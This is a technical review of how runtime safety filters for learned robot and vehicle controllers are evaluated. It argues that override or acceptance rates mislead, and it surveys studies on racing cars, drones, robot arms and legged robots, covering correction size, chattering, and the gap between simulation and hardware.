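In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested a reachability filter on the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The learned controller only steers, while a separate controller holds the speed. Twenty times a second, the filter computes where the car could be during the next second if the proposed steering angle stayed fixed. If this reachable set touches a wall or a traffic cone, a simple backup controller takes over and steers towards gaps between obstacles. The learned controller regains control once its proposals have been safe for 25 control periods, or 1.25 s.

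The filter has a budget of 25 ms for each check, half the control period, and uses it to refine its answer:

1. It divides the second into ten steps and computes a box for each.
2. If a box touches an obstacle, it abandons the pass, since the box may simply be too large.
3. It starts again with steps half as long. This doubles the number of boxes and reduces the excess.
4. Before each new pass, it estimates that the pass will take a little over twice as long as the last one. It stops if that would exceed the budget, or if the steps have become too short for reliable arithmetic.

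Musau and colleagues tried four learned controllers, all trained in simulation without the filter or any cones. Two learned by imitation: a camera network with about 1.6 million parameters and a small network that reads nine distances from a laser scanner. The other two learned by reinforcement learning. One of these has the same design as the small network, and the other is a linear formula, not a neural network. The acceptance rates, which the study reports as the share of time in which the learned controller was in use, were as follows:

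| Learned controller | Speed | Simulation with cones | Simulation without cones | Real car without cones, 25 ms budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 0.5 m/s | 78.3% | 94.1% | 12.4% |
| Camera network | 1.0 m/s | 54.0% | 78.6% | 10.0% |
| Laser network, imitation | 0.5 m/s | 83.2% | 99.3% | 24.3% |
| Laser network, imitation | 1.0 m/s | 61.4% | 94.8% | 14.4% |
| Laser network, reinforcement | 0.5 m/s | 42.6% | 50.3% | 26.2% |
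| Laser network, reinforcement | 1.0 m/s | 13.2% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| Linear controller, reinforcement | 0.5 m/s | 66.6% | 69.0% | 21.2% |
| Linear controller, reinforcement | 1.0 m/s | 46.2% | 50.0% | 23.6% |

The camera network's acceptance rate at 0.5 m/s fell from 94% in simulation to 12% on the car. Musau and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the networks, which performed poorly on real sensor data, but they say the main difficulty was the size of the track. The simulated track is at least 2 m wide everywhere, while most of the laboratory track is less than 1 m wide.

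The filter assumes that the steering angle stays fixed, which makes it especially cautious on a narrow track. If a car, treated as a point, drives at 1 m/s towards a right-angled bend, the filter rejects "straight on" as soon as the wall ahead is less than 1 m away. On a track 2 m wide, the car is by then a metre into the bend and should already be turning. On a track 0.9 m wide, the filter rejects the same command 10 cm before the bend begins. The network can output a new angle every 0.05 s and may be about to turn, but the filter doesn't account for this. Musau and colleagues call the assumption "quite conservative". They would prefer to predict the network's later commands too, but for the camera network that would mean generating the images it would receive along the way.

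Badly fitting boxes probably explain less of the drop. On the car, the filter regularly refined its prediction down to the minimum step length, and the boxes still touched a wall. Musau and colleagues ran the car with budgets of 10 ms and 25 ms. The longer budget gave a higher acceptance rate in six of the eight combinations of controller and speed, but always by less than ten percentage points, and the rates varied about as much between runs. Missed deadlines explain even less, since at most 0.07% of checks overran the 25 ms budget.

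Control returns only after a wait, so the car receives the learned controller's command only if the filter has passed that proposal and the 25 before it. If each proposal had an independent 2% chance of failing, the acceptance rate would be 0.98²⁶, or 59%. With an 8% chance, it would be 11%. Real failures cluster, for example at bends, so the actual effect is smaller. On the laboratory track, the filter also predicted a collision most of the time, so the wait accounts for only part of the overrides there. The corresponding wait is 12.45 s in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), whose final tests used a wheeled Clearpath Husky robot. The paper attributes this wait to cautious criteria in the reachability analysis, which also shrink the region where the high-performance controller may drive.

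The simulated results also support the first reading. At 1 m/s without cones, the filter accepted 95% of the commands from one controller and 11% from another, which had learned to complete laps as fast as possible and took bends aggressively. The filter and track were the same, so the difference must come from the controllers. On the real car at the same speed, the four acceptance rates lay between 10% and 24%, and the linear controller ranked first, up from third in simulation. Five runs per setting are too few to rank the controllers reliably, but the narrower spread suggests that a filter that rejects so many commands no longer distinguishes good controllers from bad ones.

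A high override rate did not guarantee safety. The real car had no collisions in 80 runs, but the simulated car had 93 in 1,440. Of those 93, 53 occurred at 1.5 m/s with the two controllers trained by imitation, and predicting further ahead eliminated them. The filter checks the proposed steering angle over a one-second prediction, but it does not check whether the backup could still avoid a crash after that, and nobody had verified the backup. The filter can therefore reject a harmless command at one bend and accept a command at another that leaves the backup unable to avoid a crash.

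### Switching on position alone

SOTER, the drone framework of Desai and colleagues, is cautious in another way because its switching test doesn't depend on the proposed command. At intervals of Δ, the decision module computes every state the drone could reach within 2Δ under any commands. If any of these states lies outside the safe region, the safe controller takes over. For a drone in a given state, the test gives the same result whether the network is steering away from a wall or straight into it. The network affects the override rate only through where it flies the drone.

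The module checks whether the drone could leave the safe region within 2Δ, rather than Δ, because it checks the state only once every Δ. If the drone cannot leave within 2Δ of one check, it still has at least Δ left at the next. If the module then switches to the safe controller, that controller acts before the drone can leave, because it also runs at least once every Δ. The module returns control to the advanced controller when the drone is in the inner region, from which no commands could take it out of the safe region within 2Δ. The advanced controller then keeps control for at least one full interval. Desai and colleagues also require that the safe controller always eventually bring the drone into this inner region, so that the drone does not stay in backup mode forever.

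A longer interval moves the switching boundary away from the obstacles, because the drone can fly further before the safe controller acts. Ignoring braking distance, a drone with a top speed of 5 m/s can cover 1.5 m in 2Δ when Δ = 0.15 s, so in a street 6 m wide the advanced controller may fly it only in the middle 3 m. With Δ = 0.3 s, the excluded strips along the walls meet in the middle and the advanced controller never gets control. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same calculation as a common technique, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest possible change of state and the length of a time step. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) count the look-ahead in points of the flight plan. When they raised it from one point to two in simulation, the drone kept further from the walls. If the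 interval is very short, the regions for switching and returning lie close together, so the drone may alternate between controllers.

Desai and colleagues timed the drone on a test route. With the advanced controller alone, it took 10 s on average but sometimes hit obstacles. It took 14 s with the filter and 24 s with the safe controller alone. The filter kept 10 of the 14 seconds that the advanced controller saved over the safe one. The advanced controller here was the PX4 autopilot's standard motion controller, not a neural network. The data-driven controller that strayed from its figure of eight was tested in a separate experiment.

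Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight over about 1,500 km, with the drone repeatedly visiting random points in a model city. The advanced components were in control more than 96% of the time. The researchers counted 109 *disengagements*, cases in which a safe controller took over and prevented a possible failure. The drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had triggered the switch, but the operating system did not run the safe controller in time for the drone to recover. The definition of a disengagement suggests that these crashes are not among the 109, in which case about one switch in four came too late. Desai and colleagues expect that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes.

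The acceptance rate does not reflect this problem, because a log of the module's decisions would show the right override at the right moment, and 34 crashes hardly affect a percentage taken over 104 hours. Some overrides may also have been unrelated to flying, because SOTER has a module that protects the battery. This module lands the drone when the charge might no longer be enough, and returns control only when the charge is above 85%. For simplicity, it always reserves the charge needed to land from the drone's greatest height, even when the drone is flying low. Overrides caused by this reserve do not measure how well the advanced controller flies.

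### When a cautious filter is right

The second reading also has a weakness, because a rejected command may be safe only by luck. Suppose a delivery robot approaches a blind corner at full speed and the filter brakes. Nobody is behind the corner, so a rerun without the override ends safely, and the override counts as a false rejection in the table above. But braking was the right decision, because the filter could not tell whether anyone was there.

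*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) makes this precise. Its filter keeps a set C of all the situations that fit the measurements so far, and certifies a proposal only if it is safe in every one of them. If better measurements shrink C, the set of proposals the filter can certify grows or stays the same. At the blind corner, a mirror that showed an empty passage would let the filter accept full speed, with no change to the robot's network. If no proposal is safe in every situation in C, the filter hands control to the backup. These overrides are justified, but they still depend more on the sensors than on the network.

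How much caution is worthwhile also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a collision is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of a collision exceeds one in a thousand. A filter that follows this rule could be right to stop even if more than 99% of its stops proved unnecessary.

The same reasoning favours fewer interventions when failures do little harm. In the robot-arm study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failure was an attempt that ran out of time, and each alarm led to a reset and a fresh attempt. For one network, about 14% of attempts failed, and a monitor that watched for lack of progress caught 88% of these failures, on average 87 steps before time ran out. The study's cost model measures losses in resets. Stopping a failing attempt early saved about 0.09 of a reset, while interrupting an attempt that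 would have succeeded lost about 1.24 resets, including the new attempt. The monitor would therefore have reduced total losses only if it interrupted less than about 1% of the successful attempts. It interrupted 7.25%, so losses would have been lower without it.

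## Why some researchers measure corrections and outcomes instead

An override rate counts every override equally, regardless of its size. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 steering commands from one car's network and shifts 100 of them by 0.1 degrees each. On a second car, it changes only one of 1,000 commands, but by 20 degrees, and the car swerves sharply. The override rates are 10% and 0.1%, so the first network looks a hundred times worse, even though its passengers wouldn't notice the corrections. The rate also leaves out timing and results, such as the 34 simulated crashes in which SOTER's backup started too late. Some researchers therefore measure how large the corrections are, how they affect the motion, and whether the machine stays safe and finishes its task.

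### Measures of size, timing and outcome

Let c_k be the proposed command minus the applied command u_k at control step k. A recording has K steps of δ seconds each, and the filter overrides O of them. These overrides form E *episodes*, which are unbroken sequences of overridden steps. Over N runs lasting T seconds in total, the machine violates a constraint V times and completes its task in S runs.

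| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Override rate | O / K |
| Mean override size | (1/O) Σ ‖c_k‖ |
| Total override size | √(Σ ‖c_k‖²) |
| Largest override | max ‖c_k‖ |
| Mean length of an override episode | Oδ / E |
| Rate of change of the applied command | √(Σ ‖(u_k − u_{k−1})/δ‖²) |
| Violations per run, or per second | V / N, or V / T |
| Task completion | S / N, usually with the average time to finish |

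Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues proposed the formulas for total size, largest override and rate of change because earlier papers had described chattering only in words. If a command has several parts, such as steering and braking, the formulas also need weights that set how much steering is equivalent to a given amount of braking.

The number of override episodes distinguishes a single braking manoeuvre of 50 steps from 50 one-step interruptions that make the machine jerk, whereas the override rate can be the same for both.

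Mean override size also has a weakness, because it averages only over the overridden steps. If the filter on the second car added 99 corrections of 0.1 degrees to its swerve, the mean would fall from 20 degrees to 0.3, but the passengers would still feel the same swerve. The total size would rise from 20 degrees to about 30.

Override size also depends on the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) treats the size of a correction as a measure of how unsafe the proposed action was. That works for comparing actions under one filter, but two filters can correct the same action by different amounts. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (Didier, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) compares three filters for a simulated car at the same 10,000 randomly sampled states, with one deliberately destabilising controller proposing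 every action, so the differences in correction size came from the filters alone. The filter that required the fastest possible return to the safe set made the largest corrections, and one with a looser, hand-tuned requirement made the smallest.

### Smaller corrections from a smoother safety function

According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters either leave a command alone or intervene fully, and researchers have paid little attention to how a filter should intervene. A barrier filter can make smaller corrections, but it needs a function h to compare the safety of two commands. Nobody can write down such a function for a constraint like "do not spill the sweets" when the robot has only camera images and its gripper position.

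*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) learns the function from images instead. People label each image as safe or failed, and a network learns a score that is positive for safe images and negative for failed ones. Reinforcement learning then estimates a safety value for each possible command, which is roughly the lowest score the robot would reach later if it acted as safely as it could after that command.

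A network trained to separate two classes tends to give nearly the same high score to all safe images, with a sudden drop at the boundary. Far from the boundary, every command then looks equally safe, and the filter detects the danger only at the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the steepest slope of the safety value is at most a constant times the steepest slope of the score, so limiting the score's slope also limits the safety value's slope. Their method, LatentCBF, adds a training penalty that keeps the slope of the score near a chosen value between safe and failed examples. It also trains the safety value on the task network's own actions, because the filter will have to evaluate those actions.

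They tested the smoothing on a simulated car that has to steer between two round obstacles, with turn rates from −2 to 2. Without a filter, the network avoided the obstacles in 41% of 100 runs. With filters, the results were as follows:

| Safety function | Filter | Mean override size | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed | Switching | 1.5 | 97% |
| Unsmoothed | Barrier | 1.3 | 97% |
| Smoothed | Switching | 2.0 | 100% |
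| Smoothed | Barrier | 1.1 | 100% |

The barrier filter's overrides were on average 45% smaller than the switching filter's with the smoothed function, but only 13% smaller with the unsmoothed one. Part of this contrast arises because smoothing made the switching filter's overrides larger. The difference between the two barrier filters is about 15%. The averages include only the steps at which a filter changed the command, so they do not measure how often it did.

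The benefit was clearer in task completion. Nakamura and colleagues had a robot arm try to pick up an open bag of sweets, in 60 trials per method. Without a filter, the arm spilled the sweets in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38% because the arm never lifted the bag in the other 62%. LatentCBF also prevented every spill, so counting violations would have rated the two filters as equal, but it raised the success rate to 80%.

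### Why gentler filters can override more often

A filter that brakes gently has to start earlier, so it overrides more steps, as the barrier filter did in the example of the car and the wall.

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) measured this effect with 83 people in a racing simulator. One group drove with a switching filter, another with a barrier filter and a third with no filter. Both filters used the same learned safety function, so they differed only in how they intervened. The barrier filter was active for more of the driving time than the switching filter (30.3% versus 19.7%), but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 versus 0.305).

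The study found no significant difference in accidents between the two filters. Drivers with the barrier filter reported a stronger sense of control and a smoother ride. The barrier filter, which drivers preferred, would look more intrusive if judged by override rate alone. A neural network has no sense of control, but sudden changes of command still jolt the machine and its passengers.

### Chattering

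A standard predictive filter minimises only the current correction, which encourages chattering, where the filter repeatedly stops and releases the controller near a constraint. The filter lets a drone fly very close to the boundary, because stopping it sooner would require a correction that isn't yet necessary, and then has to push it back hard. Once the drone is clear, the controller's next proposed action is safe, so the filter allows it and the cycle repeats.

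Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed what the filter minimises. Their version simulates what the controller would propose over the next M steps and chooses the plan with the smallest weighted sum of corrections,

w(0)‖c₀‖² + w(1)‖c₁‖² + … + w(M−1)‖c_{M−1}‖²,

where the weights w(j) = 0.85^j give later corrections less influence. With M = 1 this is the standard filter. The safety constraints stay the same, so the guarantee does too. In the drone experiments the filter planned ten steps ahead in every case, and only the number of steps over which it added up corrections varied.

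The drone was a small Crazyflie quadcopter. Its controller, a conventional one, tried to follow a path that swung 1.5 m to either side, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 m. The averages over five flights per setting were:

| | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of the applied command (m/s) | 30.3 | 23.2 | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| Total override size (m) | 2.96 | 2.89 | 2.51 | 2.03 |
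| Largest override (m) | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Override rate | 15% | 16% | 35% | 39% |

When M increased from 1 to 10, the rate of change fell by 80% and the drone's back-and-forth swing near the boundary shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm, but the override rate more than doubled. Someone who saw only the acceptance rates, 85% for M = 1 and 61% for M = 10, would probably choose the filter that made the drone shake. However, the filter with M = 10 took about 60% longer to solve its problem in simulation.

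Engineers can also penalise rapid changes of command directly. On the drone, this gave an override rate of 60%, and commands still changed at more than twice the rate measured with M = 10. In simulation, such a filter altered a fast but safe motion that the other filters did not change. A count of its overrides would therefore include some that had nothing to do with safety.

Simulating the controller at every step takes a lot of computation, so *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) uses a network to estimate future correction effort. In 100 collision-avoidance tests, the average correction effort was about 50% lower than with an ordinary barrier filter. The filter keeps the ordinary barrier conditions, so under the paper's assumptions a poor estimate would not make it unsafe. The analysis does not guarantee smaller corrections in other problems.

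Switching filters need a different remedy for chattering, because they have no correction to minimise. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* uses the control theory result that two controllers that are each stable alone can become unstable if the machine alternates between them too quickly. The filter can keep the backup in control for a minimum time, or allow some quick switches if the average time between switches is long enough. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* uses distance instead of time. Its safe region contains the states where a quadratic function V(x) is at most c, and the filter returns control to the learned controller only when V(x) is at most αc, for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.25, the machine must return to within half the region's radius. Both rules produce fewer but longer override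 episodes, so the override rate can rise as the chattering stops.

### Planned and actual violations

A filter's own predictions can make its results look better than they are. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts predicted and physical violations separately. The robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, must cross a cluttered floor without touching the objects on it. A network turns desired footholds into joint movements 50 times a second. The filter simulates the next few steps, and if it predicts a collision, it searches for safer footholds close to the original ones.

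The study reports three measures. *Tracking cost* is the distance between the original and the filtered footholds, a form of override size. *Planner violations* are planning steps at which even the filter's improved plan breaks a constraint in its own simulation. *Actual violations* are time steps at which the robot touches an object. Giving one version of the filter more rounds of search per plan had these effects in simulation:

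| | 1 round | 3 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking cost | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Planner violations | 12.8 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| Actual violations | 29.5 | 28.6 | 45.8 |
| Computing time per plan | 130 ms | 259 ms | 639 ms |

Going from three rounds to six made the plans safer and kept them slightly closer to the original footholds, but the robot touched objects in 60% more time steps. This happened because the robot keeps walking while the filter computes, and in 639 ms the network issues about 32 commands based on an older plan. Override size and planned violations both fell while actual contacts rose, so neither measure can replace a count of actual contacts.

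Delay does not explain all the contacts. Shirwatkar and colleagues attribute most of them to legs swinging between footholds and to intermediate steps that the network takes on its own, even where the footholds are safe.

### What the rejected command would have done

Even when researchers measure the size of corrections and the outcomes of runs, they don't know what a rejected command would have done. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore gives a range for the failure rate without interventions. If k of n runs end in a known failure and m others end with an intervention, that rate is between k/n and (k + m)/n, because nobody sees how the m runs would have turned out. For example, if 2 of 100 runs fail and 20 end with an intervention, the network alone would have failed in 2% to 22% of them.

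The width of this range, m/n, is the share of runs in which the filter intervened. A high intervention rate therefore means more uncertainty about the network, but does not show that the network is dangerous. Labelling the interventions "precautionary" does not narrow the range, because the label is not evidence that the runs would have ended safely without them.

Paired simulation runs with and without a filter, like those of Park and colleagues, can narrow the range. Researchers can give both runs the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates the scene. This is enough if the network always responds to the same state the same way. But many newer robot networks produce partly random actions, so a run that fails once may succeed the next time without the filter's help.

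### A placebo for interventions

In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this randomness by adding a placebo. They studied π0.5, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot motions, on four simulated tasks. They left its weights unchanged and added a monitor that detects when the arm has stalled. A small second network, the corrector, then controls the arm for 40 steps before returning control to π0.5. The corrector is meant to rescue failing tasks, but safety filters raise the same question of whether an intervention improved the outcome.

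For each task, Sheng and colleagues ran 324 scenes three times with the corrector and three times without it, giving 972 pairs. As a placebo, they ran π0.5 again on the same scenes without any intervention. They needed the placebo because three unassisted runs of the same scene produced a mix of successes and failures in 39% to 60% of scenes, depending on the task.

Let b be the success rate without help, ρ the share of failed runs that succeed when repeated with the corrector, and β the share of successful runs that fail when repeated with it. The success rate then changes by

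ρ(1 − b) − βb.

On a task in which the robot hits a block with a hammer, the baseline success rate b was 54.0%. The corrector rescued 63.5% of failed runs (ρ) and turned 29.1% of successes into failures (β). The success rate therefore rose by 0.635 × 0.460 − 0.291 × 0.540, or 13.5 percentage points, which is much less than the rescue rate suggests. In the placebo run, 43.2% of the failed runs also succeeded, so about two-thirds of the apparent rescues needed no corrector. The placebo run also turned 36.8% of successes into failures, more than the corrector did.

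On the other three tasks, the corrector had no detectable effect. One of them shows that the number of interventions is a poor guide to their value. In separate tests across the tasks, the monitor caught every failure, and on this task it also raised an alarm in 37% of successful runs. Since 34% of runs succeeded, the corrector must have intervened in roughly four runs out of five, yet the success rate fell by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance.

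Sheng and colleagues then replaced the learned corrector with a fixed rule that, after a set time, moved the arm back towards its position 120 steps earlier. On the hammer task, this raised the success rate by 15.3 points, with no detectable difference from the learned corrector. Pausing the arm instead changed the success rate by less than two points. Moving away from the stalled position seems to matter, but they found no added benefit from learning which movement to make.

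The formula also shows why interventions can do more harm as networks improve. They raise the success rate only if ρ/β is greater than b/(1 − b). For a network that succeeds half the time, the rescue rate only has to exceed the breakage rate. For one that succeeds 90% of the time, the rescue rate must be more than nine times the breakage rate, because successful runs outnumber failed ones nine to one.

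All these results come from simulation. A physical robot has no random seed, so Sheng and colleagues suggest repeating runs from the same intended arrangement of objects. Small differences between the actual arrangements would add to the variation that the placebo has to measure.

### The case for keeping the count

Researchers who report override rates can argue that the alternatives take much more work. Sheng and colleagues needed 3,888 pairs of simulated runs, plus the placebo runs, to find a clear effect on one task, while counting overrides requires only the filter's log. Researchers who count overrides also don't have to choose weights for combining steering with braking, although if the filter corrects commands, they still need a threshold for what counts as an override.

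The override count is most useful during operation, when engineers want to notice a change before it causes an accident. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots violates a constraint once in 10,000 runs, and worn brakes double that risk. In the next 1,000 runs, the expected number of violations rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so the operator will probably see none in either case. But if the share of runs with an override rises from 5% to 8%, the operator sees about 80 such runs instead of 50 and has a reason to inspect the robots. The operator could not tell from the count alone that the brakes were the cause, and the count would change only if the wear affected how the robots moved or what the filter measured.

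Researchers also use intervention rates to track improvement. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) tested a driving system that learns from its drivers' corrections, and measured the share of time drivers spent intervening over successive drives. That share was significantly lower than with a system that did not learn, though it never reached zero in the one-hour test. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends tracking the intervention rate alongside the success rate, which would show whether a system intervenes less only because it fails more.

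Override rates can be compared over time only if the filter, the threshold and the task stay the same. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* notes that records of disengagements vary with reporting practice and operating conditions, so a disengagement rate can fall because a company has changed what it counts.

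## Why acceptance changes between simulation and hardware

The same network and filter can have a different acceptance rate on a physical machine than in a simulator. The filter bases each decision on the measured state, the proposed command and, in some designs, a stored backup plan. If these inputs are the same, the filter makes the same decision, even if its prediction model fits the real machine badly. A wrong model therefore changes acceptance only indirectly, because the machine moves differently from the prediction and reaches other states, where the network proposes other commands. It affects safety directly, because the filter may accept a command from which the real machine cannot recover.

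### The braking car with real brakes

The car from the first section drives towards the wall at 2 m/s and makes a decision every 0.05 s. In simulation, the filter accepts "keep going" only if the car is at least 0.6 m from the wall, and it accepts 25 of 35 decisions, or 71%.

Suppose the real car differs in three ways. Its brakes achieve 3.2 m/s² instead of 4, they respond 0.1 s late, and the distance sensor reads 0.03 m too much. The distance needed is now

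2 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 3.2) + 0.03 = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.625 + 0.03 = 0.955 m.

A filter that allows for these differences starts braking earlier. A filter that still uses the simulator's values accepts 25 decisions in every case and brakes when the sensor reads 0.5 m:

| Difference from the simulated car | Distance needed | Decisions accepted if the filter allows for it | Speed at the wall if it does not |
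|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 m | 25 | 0 m/s |
| Weaker brakes | 0.725 m | 23 | 0.9 m/s |
| Delay of 0.1 s | 0.8 m | 23 | 1.3 m/s |
| Sensor error of 0.03 m | 0.63 m | 24 | 0.5 m/s |
| All three | 0.955 m | 21 | 1.5 m/s |

The acceptance rates are misleading here. Suppose both filters keep braking after their first override until the run ends. With all three differences present, the filter that allows for them accepts 21 of 36 decisions, or 58%, and the car stops 4.5 cm from the wall. The other filter accepts 25 of 31, or 81%, and the car crashes. Its rate is higher than in simulation because the crash ends the run before most of the braking steps.

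### Wrong parameters

A prediction model with the right equations can still have the wrong parameter values. Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, tested this on a Segway with a third wheel added so that it only had to drive forwards and backwards. The filter had to keep the vehicle within 3 m of its starting point and below 3 m/s, while the desired command was always full motor current. Gurriet had measured the vehicle's properties and computed a safe set for any mass between 70 and 75 kg. The empty vehicle stayed in this set, but when it carried a 57 kg weight it left the set and the filter's optimisation problem no longer had a solution. When Gurriet recomputed the set for 70 to 130 kg, the vehicle stayed inside with and without the weight.

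The extra weight probably also delayed the first override. At full current, the loaded vehicle accelerates only a little more than half as fast, so it takes longer to reach the speeds and positions at which the filter intervenes. When the filter does intervene, it relies on far more braking than the motors can deliver. So acceptance can rise in the same run in which the vehicle leaves the safe set.

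Engineers can instead fit the model to each machine. Musau and colleagues used different parameters for the simulated and the real racing car, so their filter was not exactly the same in the two tests.

Sometimes nobody can measure the parameters in advance, for example when a robot has to lift an unfamiliar object. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, simulated two robot arms that pass a box from one to the other without knowing its mass or how slippery it is. Their filter works as follows:

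1. It simulates the whole plan once with the most likely mass and friction.
2. It picks out the moments at which the grip is closest to slipping or a motor is closest to its limit.
3. It recomputes only those moments, for 48 × 48 combinations of mass and friction.
4. It averages the resulting risk scores, weighted by how likely each combination is, and accepts the plan if the average at every such moment is below a tolerance.

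If the plan fails the check, the robot can probe the box to narrow the range of likely values and then check again. The filter may therefore reject a plan before the probe and accept it afterwards, even though the box and the network haven't changed.

### Unmodelled dynamics

Better parameters don't help if the equations leave out something important. Many car filters use a *kinematic* model, which assumes that the tyres never slide. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, tested a barrier filter with such a model on a simulated racing car whose tyres could lose grip and whose steering and motor responded with a lag. The car had to get through 200 cluttered track layouts at each of two speeds. The number of runs in which it hit something or left the track was as follows:

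| | 3.5 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without a filter | 1 | 12 |
| Planner with the kinematic filter | 58 | 70 |
| Planner with a filter that learned the car's dynamics | 0 | 0 |

The kinematic filter made the car much less safe than it was without a filter. Vamsi and colleagues explain that the filter's certificate applies to a vehicle whose motion follows different equations. Wrong acceptances alone cannot explain the result, because a filter that accepted every command would have left the planner's safety record unchanged. The filter must have overridden commands that would have worked and substituted ones that were safe only in its model. The table of causes in the section on the filter's caution does not list these harmful overrides, and an override rate does not distinguish them from useful ones.

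The learned dynamics also had limits. At 6 m/s the front tyres ran out of grip, so the computed effect of steering on the car's safety near a wall changed sign, and the filter steered the car into the wall. All these tests were simulations that used the more detailed equations in place of the real car. Vamsi and colleagues leave transfer to hardware as an open question.

### Measurement noise and bias

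Simulated filters often receive the exact state, while physical sensors add random errors (noise) and constant errors (bias). Noise matters most near the filter's limit. Suppose a robot waits 2 cm inside the limit, where a filter with exact measurements accepts every command. The measured position falls outside the limit at about 2.3% of steps if the position error has a standard deviation of 1 cm, and at about 16% if the standard deviation is 2 cm. A latched filter overrides more steps, since each false alarm keeps the backup in control for a while. If the robot is slightly outside the limit, the same noise causes false acceptances instead.

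Sensor bias shifts every decision in the same direction. If a distance sensor always reads 3 cm too high, the filter always intervenes 3 cm too late. If it reads 3 cm too low, the filter intervenes early, which reduces performance but not safety. Repeating the test doesn't reveal the bias, because every run contains it.

Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, added noise to the measured joint positions and speeds of their simulated robot arm. The success rate of the full solver, which computes a new optimal plan at every step, fell by 49 percentage points when the errors were at most 1 milliradian in position and 1 milliradian per second in speed. One milliradian is about 0.06 degrees and moves the tip of a one-metre arm by a millimetre. Their recurrent network kept its success rate of 91.3% with errors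 ten times as large.

These runs had no safety filter, so they measure success rather than acceptance. Clement and colleagues do not explain why the solver was so sensitive. One possible reason is that optimal plans often run close to a constraint, so a small error can put the measured state where the solver finds no valid plan. A solver failure ended the run, whereas a network always produces a command, even when no valid plan exists. A filter that checks plans could have the same problem as the solver, because it tests the same constraints from the same noisy state.

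### Delay and missed deadlines

Sensing, computing and actuation all take time, so the machine has already left the state that the filter checked by the time a command takes effect. At 2 m/s, a car travels another 10 cm for each extra 0.05 s of delay.

Gurriet tested timing on the same Segway. The filter's set allowed for a control period of up to 0.01 s, which Gurriet expressed as an uncertainty of 3.1 cm in position and 2.8 cm/s in speed. The vehicle stayed in the set when the filter ran at least this fast, but left it when the filter ran only every 0.1 s. With a set computed for the longer period, the vehicle stayed inside in every run. The vehicle and its model were the same in all the tests, so the slower loop alone was enough to make the vehicle leave the original set.

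A simulator can also hide computing time by stopping its clock while the filter works. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, measured how long networks and barrier filters took on processors for spacecraft. The task was to inspect another spacecraft, and they estimated that it needed at most ten decisions per second. On a radiation-tolerant processor, the networks typically took about 0.025 ms. The filters had these times for random proposals from safe states:

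| Filter | Typical time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set computed in advance, quadratic program | 0.12 ms | 0.40 ms |
| Safe set found by simulating the backup in 1 s steps | 5.6 ms | 8.7 ms |
| Prediction 10 s ahead, nonlinear solver | 8.8 ms | 60,000 ms |

The typical computation times were all well under the 100 ms control period. But the nonlinear solver sometimes ran for a minute, or 600 control periods, before it was stopped. Even the simplest filter could be late on another board, where it typically took 4.4 ms but sometimes took as long as 148 ms.

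The solver also finishes sooner when the proposed command is already safe. With proposals from a network that received all the task's measurements, the nonlinear filter's longest computing time fell from 60 seconds to 13 ms. With a network that received only position and speed, it was still 29 seconds. A network that makes worse proposals on hardware can therefore cause missed deadlines as well as ordinary rejections.

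The effect of a missed deadline on the acceptance rate depends on what the software does next:

- If it applies the backup, the log records an override and acceptance falls.
- If it repeats the previous command, the log may record either result, depending on how the engineers defined acceptance.
- If it sends the proposal without waiting for the check, acceptance stays high although the filter has checked nothing.

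An operating system can also delay the backup after the filter has chosen it, as in SOTER's simulated crashes.

### Different proposals and new states

The network may also behave differently on hardware, even if the filter's model is perfect. A camera network trained on simulated images may misjudge a real bend and propose the wrong steering angle. A filter that gets the car's position from another sensor may correctly reject the proposal. Acceptance then falls because the network performs worse on real images, which is consistent with the first reading of the rate.

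Dunlap and colleagues describe how a network in an unfamiliar situation may choose a poor command that takes the machine even further from the situations the network has learned. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, small early errors in long robot tasks can build up unnoticed and cause a failure only at a later step, such as contact with an object. In such cases, acceptance in the first few seconds is a poor guide to acceptance over the whole task.

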